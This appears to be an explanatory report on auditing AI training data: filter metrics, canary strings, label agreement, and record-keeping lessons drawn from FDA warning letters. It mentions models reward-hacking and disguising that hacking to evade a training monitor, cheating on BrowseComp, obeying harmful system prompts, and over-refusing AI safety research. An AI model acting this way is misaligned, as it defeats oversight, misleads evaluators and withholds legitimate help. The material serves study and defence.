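Suppose a lab has collected 10 million documents and wants to remove the 10,000 (0.1 percent) that contain dangerous instructions. A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it removes. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful.

With a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the filter produces these results:

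| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

The filter's precision is 9,500 / 109,400, or 8.7 percent, so more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the filter classifies 99.0 percent of documents correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would score 99.9 percent.

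Precision also depends on how common harmful documents are. If half the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 99 percent. Testing a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents will therefore give a far higher precision than the filter will have on real data.

People also use these terms differently. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method for finding poisoned images, which an attacker has altered to make a model misclassify something. In one test on 50,000 images, the method found more than 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. The paper reports 35 to 51 percent false positives, meaning the share of removed images that were clean. By the definition above, the false-positive rate was about 0.5 to 1 percent.

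Most filters give each document a score and remove those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a safety filter. *DETER* (2026) describes experiments in keeping medical knowledge out of a language model, with medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous subjects. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in the training data. The researchers instead chose a threshold that removed 99 percent of them at a precision of 45 percent, which meant discarding a fifth of all the text.

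### Finding what a filter missed

In the worked example, only about 1 in 20,000 of the kept documents is harmful. Someone would have to read about 59,000 kept documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, according to the formula for finding rare faults in a random sample. The lab can measure recall with much less work by planting documents that it knows are harmful. If it plants 1,000 and the filter removes 950, recall on documents of that kind is 95 percent, give or take 1.4 points. Each planted document needs an identifier so that the lab can delete the 50 that the filter missed before training.

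Planted items also make it possible to distinguish between filters that remove similar numbers of items. Meta-Sift, another method tested on the poisoned images, removed 1,000 images every time, about as many as SAGE, but caught at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned ones.

The planted documents have to resemble the real ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier of these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, and a smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. Yet when the researchers used both classifiers in sequence on the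 real training data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. It reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. Guessing would give 25 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. They also read samples of the documents the filter had flagged and found that these contained the information it was meant to find. This checked the filter's precision but could not reveal harmful documents it had missed.

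Artificial examples have a similar weakness when used to check conversation filters. Anthropic's *nuclear safeguards for ai* notes that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to reproduce artificially. The company also got an unplanned blind test when its nuclear classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts that staff, unaware it was running, had sent as part of their routine work.

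A lab can make planted items harder to catch by disguising them. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview disguise examples of reward hacking that Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught. After one rewrite, the monitor still flagged every type of reward hacking often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 versions, about 40 percent of the types fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

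A filter can also be tested on data with nothing to find. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned data and includes runs on clean collections, where every removal is a false positive. The filter sometimes removed items anyway. A lab that looked only at the number of removals might have concluded that it was under attack.

Reading a sample is still worthwhile. In the worked example, 200 randomly chosen removed documents would include about 17 harmful ones. The rest would show which harmless subjects the filter removes too often. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the model may learn little virology if most of the mistakes fall on virology textbooks. Among the kept documents, reviewers should mainly read those that scored just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. They should also read some chosen at random, because a harmful document in an unfamiliar language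 may get a very low score.

A second filter can help estimate how many harmful documents the first one missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 800 harmful documents found by filter A and 750 found by filter B, with 600 found by both. Filter A then caught 600 of B's 750, or 80 percent. If the filters make independent mistakes, A also caught about 80 percent of all the harmful documents, so the total is about 1,000 and A missed about 200. Together the filters found 950, so both missed about 50. If both filters tend to overlook the same kind of document, these estimates are too low.

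Anthropic corrected published BrowseComp scores after a better filter found cases of cheating that an older one had missed. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, and a model can cheat by finding a page that contains the answers. According to the changelog of Claude Sonnet 4.6's system card (the report a company publishes about a model's tests), Anthropic found nine more cases and marked them as wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. In a version of the test with several agents, Anthropic found 11 cases and reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked. The agents still answered five correctly, so marking all 11 as wrong would have made the score too low.

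### Counting the data and confirming the version

The simplest check is to confirm that the number of documents going into each step equals the number kept plus the number removed. If 10 million go in, and the filter removes 109,400 but passes on only 9,640,600, then 250,000 are unaccounted for, perhaps because the program skipped files it could not read.

The lab should make the same count for each source, since a small dataset can go missing without noticeably changing the total. Anthropic reports such a case in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Early versions of Opus 4 were far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that a business or developer gives a model before a conversation begins. When the system prompt described Opus 4 as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the model tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating,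 Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts.

A table listing every planned dataset beside the number of examples used would have shown a zero for the missing one. Catching the omission might not have solved the whole problem, since Anthropic doubts that it was the only cause and had to change its training in several ways. The final model very rarely behaved like this.

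A count can also expose an imbalance that can't be found by inspecting items one at a time. Anthropic found that Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The cause was an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour, which had led the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. A table of refusal rates by prompt style in the training examples would show the problem, even though each example might look fine on its own.

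The lab then has to confirm that it trained on the filtered files and not on an earlier copy. When the filter finishes, a program can calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the data change. The training software calculates the fingerprint again and does not start if the two differ. The lab can also add a harmless marker document that the filter should remove, then search for it in the batches that reach the model.

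Even a company's own account of its training data can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic had actually combined the public training and test puzzles and split them again, so the model had trained on some of both. It later replaced the original chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a separate set of puzzles that it had not used in training.

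Labs also need to check what information a filter uses. Some of the fine-tuning data for Mythos Preview came from earlier models' transcripts, and Anthropic let filters read the reasoning in them. If a filter discards transcripts in which the model mentions cheating, the new model learns from transcripts that don't mention it. This could make the new model's reasoning less informative, just as a grader that penalises such statements could.

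### How canary strings work and how they fail

Some text, such as test questions, is harmless to readers but should stay out of training. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that authors put in such a document so that AI companies can find and exclude it. According to the forum post *reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced the idea in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that a filter for the original would catch them too.

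An exact search for the canary string is fast and produces almost no false positives, but it misses copies of the document that no longer contain the string. Someone may post one question on a forum without the header, translate it, or retype it from a screenshot. The lab's own software can also separate text from the string. If it splits a long file into ten pieces before filtering, and the string appears only at the top, the filter removes one piece and keeps nine. The lab should therefore search before splitting, and benchmark authors should put the string in every item.

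Copied text can mislead a model when it enters the training data without its context, as happened with Claude Opus 4. In an earlier study, Anthropic gave a model a fictional scenario in which its training was meant to serve a chicken company called Jones Foods, then published the transcripts. About 150,000 of them entered Opus 4's training data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. Anthropic then found that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes responded as if the story were true. When a tester used the study's format and asked "How are you?", the model's output included a reminder to put the interests of Jones Foods first.

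Anthropic trained the model on the study's prompts with answers based on an older model that had not seen the transcripts. This removed most, but not all, of the behaviour. Small experiments suggested that the data had not affected the model more broadly, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the study. It has since added canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. A check for missing fields would have been a second defence, because all of these records lacked a system prompt they should have had.

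Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, so some documents containing it must have reached their training data. This does not prove that the models saw any test questions, because people also quote the string in blog posts. Google has chosen to search for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter on canaries. This search also catches copies that have lost the string. A forum post argues that companies should do both, since a search for known questions can miss other material that authors wanted to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini agreed but considered Google's method stronger.

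A slightly damaged canary calls for an approximate search. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, first looks for its 28-character string exactly, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window along the text and computes

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string)

One wrong character gives a similarity of 0.96. The benchmark uses this method to search models' outputs, but a lab could also use it on documents before training.

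AgentFairBench puts the same string in its public files and its private questions. If a model reproduces the string, the maintainers can't suspect a leak of the private questions until they find out whether the model's developers had access to the public files. Using a different string in each set would make the source clearer.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of a safety filter. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can undo safeguards that the developer added to such a model after training, but teaching the model what it never learned is harder.

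The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, had extracted from 15,231 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a smaller model trained on labelled examples scored the remaining documents, and the filter removed those above a threshold. A stronger version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents for the main part of training. The two-stage version added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

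O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions about less dangerous biology that is related to weapons. They left out the 32 percent of multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side, which made guessing harder.

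| Main training | Final stage of training | Multiple choice | Second format | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent in both formats, so the filtered models' scores in the second format show almost no useful knowledge. The filtering also withstood deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so a model with a search tool might find what the filter had removed.

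The results of training are better evidence for the filter than its published error rates. O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist caught 98 percent of relevant documents in two test sets. The first consisted of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The second added web pages labelled by Llama, but the blocklist had already caught all of those pages, so it could not miss any of them. Judging by the published figures, it missed the same 194 or so documents in both sets. The 98 percent therefore doesn't show how well the blocklist catches web pages that discuss the subject in words that aren't on it. Measuring that would have required labelling some pages that the blocklist had let through.

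The blocklist's precision in actual use was probably lower than its test results. It was 58 percent on the first test set and 44 percent on the second, but more than a third of the documents in each set were relevant, which raises precision. Of the roughly 75,000 web pages that the blocklist caught and Llama judged, only 11 percent were relevant. If those pages were typical, the blocklist alone removed about 30 million harmless documents from a collection of 410 million. This is plausible, because the list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The general tests show little damage, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't measure.

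### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and can still miss a dangerous paragraph in an ordinary article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford tested a filter that works on individual tokens, again targeting medicine. The training software either ignores the medical tokens when it adjusts the weights or replaces them with a special marker.

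For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The effect also grew with model size. An unfiltered model could match the medical performance of the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Matching the document-filtered model took about one thirtieth of the computing power.

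Filters meant to improve the general quality of text may help small models but be unnecessary for larger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied training with large amounts of computing power and limited data, and found that models benefited even from documents whose words were in random order. A lab should therefore compare filtered and unfiltered data again when it trains much larger models, even if the filter passed earlier tests.

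The trained model also needs testing after its later stages of training, because they can raise the rate of unsafe outputs. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe images after researchers removed every training image that any of their judges flagged. Fine-tuning the models on only safe images then increased the unsafe rate. The researchers suggest this happened because the models had become more capable and realistic in general.

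### Four ways to check labels

Labels need similar checks, but the right answer is often less clear. A lab should begin with written guidelines that explain what to do when two goals conflict. For example, if one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to understand, two careful labellers may choose differently every time unless the guidelines state which matters more. Worked examples of difficult cases help more than general advice. Labellers also need a way to mark a tie or an item they can't judge.

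Labs can check whether a labeller is paying attention by mixing test items with known answers into the ordinary work. Someone who labels 400 comparisons a week might receive 20 test items. A careful labeller with a 5 percent error rate would get about one wrong, and someone choosing at random would get about ten. These items are usually easy because the lab has to be sure of the answers, so they reveal little about how well a labeller judges hard cases.

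For hard cases, the lab can give the same item to several people who work separately. An experienced reviewer then settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication, ideally without knowing who chose what. The reviewer should also record the reason for each disagreement, since a reason that recurs probably points to a gap in the guidelines. Some items on which everyone agreed should go to the reviewer too, because several people can miss the same fault. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified had all passed a review by three experts.

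### Cohen's kappa

The share of items on which two labellers agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person chooses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

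Suppose two labellers compare 100 pairs of answers, and both choose answer A 70 percent of the time:

| | Second labeller chooses A | Second labeller chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller chooses A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First labeller chooses B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of cases and B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is then

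(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

If both labellers chose A 90 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 82 percent, and the same 80 percent raw agreement would give a kappa of −0.11. This could happen when labellers look for rare harmful answers. Out of 100 answers, they might agree that 80 are harmless and each mark ten others as harmful, with no overlap, so all of their raw agreement would come from harmless answers.

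Kappa from a small sample is imprecise. With 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.52 has a margin of error of about ±0.19, and 1,000 pairs would reduce it to about ±0.06.

### What an agreement score can detect

Labels can be bad because a labeller makes careless mistakes, because careful labellers disagree, or because the instructions or interface are faulty. The first two problems lower agreement between labellers, but they can't be distinguished by the level of agreement alone.

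If two labellers agree on 80 percent of items, each could be slipping at random on about 11 percent of them, or they could be making no mistakes but have different opinions about 20 percent. To find out which, the lab can give each person some of the same items again a few weeks later. Labellers who slip at random will match their earlier choices only about 80 percent of the time, while those with firm opinions will repeat nearly all of theirs.

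Labelling mistakes and real disagreements also need different remedies. If three labellers each independently mislabel 11 percent of items, a majority vote is wrong on about 3.5 percent. But if people really disagree, a vote hides the minority's opinion, so the lab should keep the individual choices. A reward model can then learn that 60 percent of people prefer one answer, rather than that the answer is simply better.

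Measuring agreement between labellers is least useful for finding faults that affect all their labels. Suppose the software that saves the results records every vote for answer A as a vote for B, and every vote for B as a vote for A. The labellers still agree on 80 percent of items and kappa is still 0.52, but a reward model trained on these labels will learn to give the worse answers higher scores.

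If the swap affects only one of the two labellers, agreement falls from 80 to 20 percent and kappa falls to −0.38. A kappa this negative is good evidence of reversed labels, because carelessness alone would only move it towards zero. If the interface shuffles the answers separately for each labeller and the software doesn't record the order, the saved choices become random and kappa falls to about zero.

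| Fault | Agreement between labellers | The same labeller asked again | Items with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | Falls | Falls | More errors |
| Real disagreement | Falls | Stays high | Few errors |
| Faulty instruction for everyone | Stays high or rises | Stays high | Few errors, if the lab used the same instruction to write the answers |
| Swapped answers for everyone | No change | No change | Almost all wrong in the saved data |
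| Swapped answers for one person | Negative kappa | No change | Almost all of that person's answers wrong in the saved data |

Test items catch swapped answers only if the lab checks them in the final data. If the interface grades them right after the click, the swap may happen later and be missed. A better test is to send a few obvious comparisons through the whole pipeline, with the good answer on the left in half of them, and check the file that the reward model will train on. Balancing the positions also shows whether labellers tend to choose the answer they see first.

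A faulty instruction is harder to catch, because labellers can follow it and still agree with each other. The labellers in OpenAI's 2019 experiment weren't told to penalise copying, so they could agree that a copied summary was good. A clearer version of the same instruction might have raised kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, without improving the labels. To catch this kind of fault, someone who knows what the lab wants has to read the chosen answers and judge whether a model should learn to imitate them.

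### When the labellers are AI models

AI labellers are cheap and don't get tired, but like the nine AI judges described earlier, they can agree because they make the same mistakes. A lab can test for this by comparing agreement with accuracy. Suppose two models each label 90 percent of items correctly, and every item has two possible labels. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of items and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 96 percent, both must be wrong on 8 percent. With equal numbers of the two labels, the shared mistakes raise kappa from 0.64 to 0.92 even though each model's accuracy is unchanged, so a manager would be wrong to take the higher kappa as a sign of quality. The test needs a sample of items that experts have labelled independently, because agreement between the models doesn't measure their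 accuracy.

Agreement between human labellers can be misleading if they use AI. Labellers paid by the item can save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better. If three of them ask the same chatbot, their choices will agree almost perfectly but reflect only one model's opinion. Ordinary test items won't catch this, because they are easy enough for a chatbot to answer correctly. The lab could instead include items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and look for labellers who make the same unusual mistakes. It could also have a small group label some of the items under supervision and compare the results.

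A similar problem may have affected Anthropic's weapons filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents, and the classifier based on the same model did best at labelling them. Chen and colleagues attribute the classifier's failure on real data to differences between those documents and the test set. One difference may be that harmful documents written by people are more varied than those written by a model, which the same model can easily recognise.

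Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to help define which text was medical, to remove unsuitable documents from the test data, and to judge the trained models' answers to health questions. If Claude was wrong about what counts as medicine, the same mistake could have affected both the filter and the tests. They also tested the models on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, whose answers did not come from Claude. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on these, which is much better evidence that the filter worked than the results that depended on Claude.

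### How much damage wrong labels do

To measure the effect of label errors on a filter, Rathi and Radford reversed some of their classifier's decisions. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. Reversing a random 5 percent of its decisions would raise this error rate to about 15 percent. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, but further errors had less effect once the rate was high.

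A lab can partly make up for poor labels by lowering the filter's threshold. In the experiments, this removed nearly all the medical text while leaving enough other text for larger models to learn from, although performance fell somewhat on every subject. The researchers also trained a large classifier on labels from a smaller, weaker one. The large classifier was more accurate than the smaller one when the labels applied to individual tokens, but less accurate when they applied to whole documents. A lab that trains one model on another's labels should therefore check both against trusted labels rather than assume that the larger model will be more accurate.

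A single wrong label can also have a visible effect. In the video commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Papirus describes a math problem for which Claude Opus 4.6 was given a wrong answer during training. The model repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48. A lab could search its training records for cases where the model's reasoning reaches one answer but the model gives another, and have someone check the stored answers to those problems.

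Some researchers are trying to make training less dependent on complete labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a method that directs what a model learns from labelled harmful text into a particular set of weights, which the developer can later remove. Harmful text that the labellers missed tends to affect the same weights. According to the paper, earlier work found that such methods still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled, a level at which ordinary filtering fails.

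## What records should a lab keep, and what do FDA warning letters teach about them?

OpenAI scanned old training runs and found that graders had read its models' reasoning. It could do this only because it had kept detailed records of those runs. A lab that saves only final scores can't investigate a fault it learns about later. US law requires drug makers to keep complete records. When FDA inspectors find serious gaps, the agency may send the company a warning letter. It publishes these letters, so anyone can read how record-keeping fails in practice.

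### The audit-trail rule

Part 11, the US regulation on electronic records, requires an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or deleted data. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the government's online text of the rule, states that the software itself must record the date and time of each of these actions. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it describes, and the FDA may review and copy it.

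Suppose an analyst in the tablet laboratory described earlier gets a result of 94.5 milligrams, just below the limit of 95. She then changes the purity entered for the standard from 98 to 99 percent, and the software recalculates the result as 95.5. She may have been correcting a typing mistake or making a bad batch pass. Without an audit trail, the file contains only the new purity and the passing result. An audit trail also shows a reviewer the old purity, the failing result and the time of the change, and the reviewer can then check the purity on the standard's label.

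The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance document for drug makers, lists what the agency expects in a chromatograph's audit trail: the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to measure the peaks, and the details of any reprocessing. The company should also document why it reprocessed the data. Some audit trails record actions on the system itself, such as attempts to log in or delete a file.

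### Five properties of a good record

Data integrity is the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. The FDA expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate, which the industry shortens to ALCOA. All five apply easily to an AI lab:

| Property | Meaning | How an AI lab might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what did the work | Ten researchers start training runs from one shared account |
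| Legible | People can still read and understand it | Only a program that the lab has deleted can open the log |
| Contemporaneous | Someone or something recorded it at the time | A researcher fills in the settings from memory a week later |
| Original | It is the first record or a true copy | The lab keeps a picture of a graph but not the scores behind it |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | The report names version 3 of a filter, but the run used version 2 |

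A value also needs its metadata, the information that gives it meaning. The FDA's example is the number 23, which is useless without a unit such as milligrams. An evaluation score of 23 percent is also useless if nobody knows which model, questions and grader produced it.

Pictures and printouts are often poor substitutes for the original data. A lab can reexamine a full infrared spectrum on a computer, but a printout that shows only part of it may leave out signs of a contaminant. Similarly, a saved graph of the average reward can't show whether the reward fell for one kind of task.

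A record can have all five properties and still mislead if the company has discarded other records of the same test. This was the main problem at Ava.

### The warning letter to Ava

Ava Inc. makes finished drugs and active ingredients in Willowbrook, Illinois. FDA investigators inspected its plant from October 6 to 21, 2025. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026), dated April 14, describes what they found.

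Analysts shared a username and password for the liquid chromatography equipment that tested drugs for impurities. An audit trail can't identify the person responsible when everyone uses the same account. Analysts also had administrator privileges, which let them modify and delete data. The investigators found several deleted gas chromatography sequences (series of measurements) in the recycle bin. Some came from checks that the instrument was working properly, and others from tests of whether a drug keeps its quality in storage.

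Ava replied that an employee had broken its rules by deleting the files without telling a supervisor. It also said a software update had let users bypass "User-Security Access Restrictions" and that it had since turned off automatic updates. The FDA does not say whether it confirmed this account. The agency called the response inadequate because Ava had given too little detail about how managers would make sure the fixes worked and had not assessed all its other record systems.

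If Ava's account is right, nobody checked the access limits after the update. Turning off automatic updates prevents a repeat but may leave security holes unpatched. A better precaution is to log in as an ordinary analyst after every update, try to delete a file, and confirm that the software blocks the deletion. An AI lab could run the same test automatically on the storage that holds its evaluation results.

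The audit trail for another instrument, an infrared spectrometer, showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025, but its daily usage log and Ava's testing records showed that staff had tested drugs with it that week. An analyst told the investigators that the system crashed often, though the letter doesn't establish whether the crashes caused the gap. The investigators could see the gap only because other records covered the same work, and anyone who had compared the records earlier could have found it too.

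### Trial injections

To test a sample, an analyst injects a little of it into the chromatograph and gets a graph called a chromatogram. Ava's analysts often made a "trial injection" first, from a reserved position in the sample tray. Ava said this was to check that the instrument was ready. But the analysts used the drug they were about to test, so each trial also gave them an early look at the result.

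In one case, an analyst used liquid chromatography to measure an impurity in a solution for the skin. The trial result was within the limit, but the analyst injected the sample again from another position, got a lower result, and reported only that one. The laboratory notebook did not show how the analyst had prepared the first sample.

In a second, more serious case, an analyst used gas chromatography to measure the content of a solution during manufacture, and the trial result was too high. After another trial injection, the analyst repeated the test from a different position, got a result within the limits, and reported it. Nobody reported or investigated the failures. Only an investigation could have shown whether they came from an unsettled instrument, as Ava suggested, or from a bad batch.

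Ava's written procedure for gas chromatography required a trial injection "only for information purposes" and excluded it from the raw data. The FDA found this particularly concerning because the procedure directed staff to break basic manufacturing rules. An auditor who checked only whether analysts followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong with leaving out the trial results. Ava told the FDA that an operator had violated company procedure by not recording a trial, which is hard to reconcile with its gas chromatography procedure.

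Ava removed the requirement for trial injections from its liquid chromatography procedure in 2022, but analysts kept making them. For active ingredients, Ava did not save the trial chromatograms in its testing system or batch records. However, the system's activity log still listed samples that the instrument had run from the trial position between October 2023 and October 2025.

The FDA allows laboratories to check an instrument before use. Under its 2018 guidance, the check should normally use a standard solution, whose correct result the laboratory already knows. If a company uses a real sample instead, the sample should be well characterised and come from a different batch. This way, the laboratory can confirm that the instrument works without learning whether the batch to be tested will pass.

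### What the FDA demanded

The FDA gave Ava 15 working days to respond, or to explain a delay and give a timetable. Its demands included:

- an independent review of every trial injection in the past five years, with the first result, the results used to release the product, and whether affected batches were still on the market
- an investigation of every failing trial result that nobody had investigated at the time
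- an independent review of the failing results that Ava had declared invalid over three years, for products still within their expiry dates in the US
- a list of all laboratory hardware and software, with each user's privileges and the state of each audit trail
- an explanation of how Ava would keep administrator rights away from the people who run tests
- interviews with current and former employees about the causes of the inaccurate data
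- an assessment of the risk to patients
- a commitment to annual audits by a consultant for at least two years

The review of trial injections shows how hard it is to make up for deleted records. If the chromatogram is gone, an activity log can show that an injection took place but not whether the drug passed. Ava might have to retest stored samples, if it still has any, or accept that it can't know. Saving the chromatogram at the time would have taken almost no effort.

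### The "Test" folder

The FDA had described almost the same practice 11 years earlier. In a letter dated March 31, 2015, it cited Hospira, a maker of injectable drugs, for violations at its plant in Liscate, Italy. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Posts Warning Letter for Hospira Facility in Italy*, the server for the plant's chromatography data had a "Test" folder where analysts could delete anything, and someone had deleted data. The backup system overwrote its copies. The folder had no audit trail, so Hospira could not tell what kinds of injections analysts had made, who had made them, or when the data had disappeared.

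A drug-industry forum in China posted the text of the letter with a translation, under the title *警告信* (2015) ("Warning Letter"). According to the letter, analysts ran trial injections of real samples in the "Test" folder, began the official test immediately afterwards, and deleted the trial data. In another case, a sample failed a test of whether each dose contains the right amount of drug. Analysts retested it on a different instrument without starting the investigation that Hospira's procedure required. They left these injections out of the record, and the raw data files were later deleted.

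Hospira said it used the folder to prepare the instruments and find out when they were ready. Ava later gave a similar explanation for its trial injections. Hospira promised to prevent deletions on that server, but the FDA also wanted to know how the company would protect new folders and turn on and review audit trails on all its analytical systems. The agency had found a similar problem at a Hospira plant in India in December 2013. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2017) ended the Italian case more than two years after the warning.

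Some laboratories still lack audit trails. On May 22, 2026, the FDA sent a letter to the Mexican company Laboratorios Jaloma, according to the ECA Academy's *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail*. Jaloma had not activated the audit trail on a gas chromatograph, several data files were missing, and file creation and modification times were inaccurate. Wrong times make it hard to establish the order of events, such as whether an analyst changed a setting before or after seeing a result.

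### What warning letters cannot show

Warning letters cover only companies that the FDA inspected and decided to cite, so they don't show how common these faults are. A rise in the number of letters doesn't necessarily mean the faults are becoming more common either, since the FDA may have carried out more inspections or looked harder at computer records.

The letters probably also overrepresent companies that left some evidence. Investigators found Ava's trial injections through leftover chromatograms and an activity log. If the company had deleted both, its records might have seemed cleaner. The letters also rarely show whether a drug was defective. Ava's failing result may have been an instrument error, and the FDA faults the company for not finding out. The agency adds that the plant may have violations beyond those it lists.

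The letters are therefore most useful as examples of how records fail. An AI lab can't use them to estimate how likely these failures are among its own staff, but it can use them to decide what to look for, such as shared accounts, folders where nobody logs activity, and trial runs whose results aren't counted.

### Unreported evaluation runs

An AI lab can repeat Ava's mistake without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a safety evaluation has 200 prompts and the lab allows at most 8 failures. An engineer runs it and gets 11 failures. She suspects that one of the model's tools was set up badly, restarts the machine and gets 9. After another small adjustment she gets 7, and she reports 7 because everything now seems to work. She thinks of the first two runs as attempts to get the evaluation working, and Ava's analysts thought of their trial injections the same way.

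If the model really fails 5 percent of the time, it should fail about 10 of the 200 prompts on average, which is over the limit. The number varies by chance, however, and the probability of 8 or fewer failures in one run is

P(X ≤ 8) = Σ (200 choose k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200−k), summed from k = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.327.

The chance that at least one of n independent runs passes is 1 − (1 − 0.327)^n:

| Runs | Chance that at least one passes |
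|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 98% |

With five runs, a model that should fail will probably produce at least one passing report. If the lab instead combines all five results, with a limit of 40 failures in 1,000 answers, the model has only about an 8 percent chance of passing. The extra runs are valuable evidence unless the lab selects among them, which makes the result misleading.

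This calculation assumes the model has the same independent 5 percent chance of failing on every prompt. If it always fails the same ten prompts and never fails the others, every run gives ten failures, so repeating the evaluation adds no information. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested 12 combinations of model, settings and supporting software, running each one ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. An engineer could therefore report an improvement of two or three points just by choosing a lucky run.

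Repetition mattered even more in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). Differences between agent configurations explained 46.1 percent of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9 percent came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. By the standard formula for averaging, averaging five runs of each configuration would raise the share explained by configuration to about 81 percent.

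Selective reporting has affected at least one prominent ranking. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta had 27 private models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

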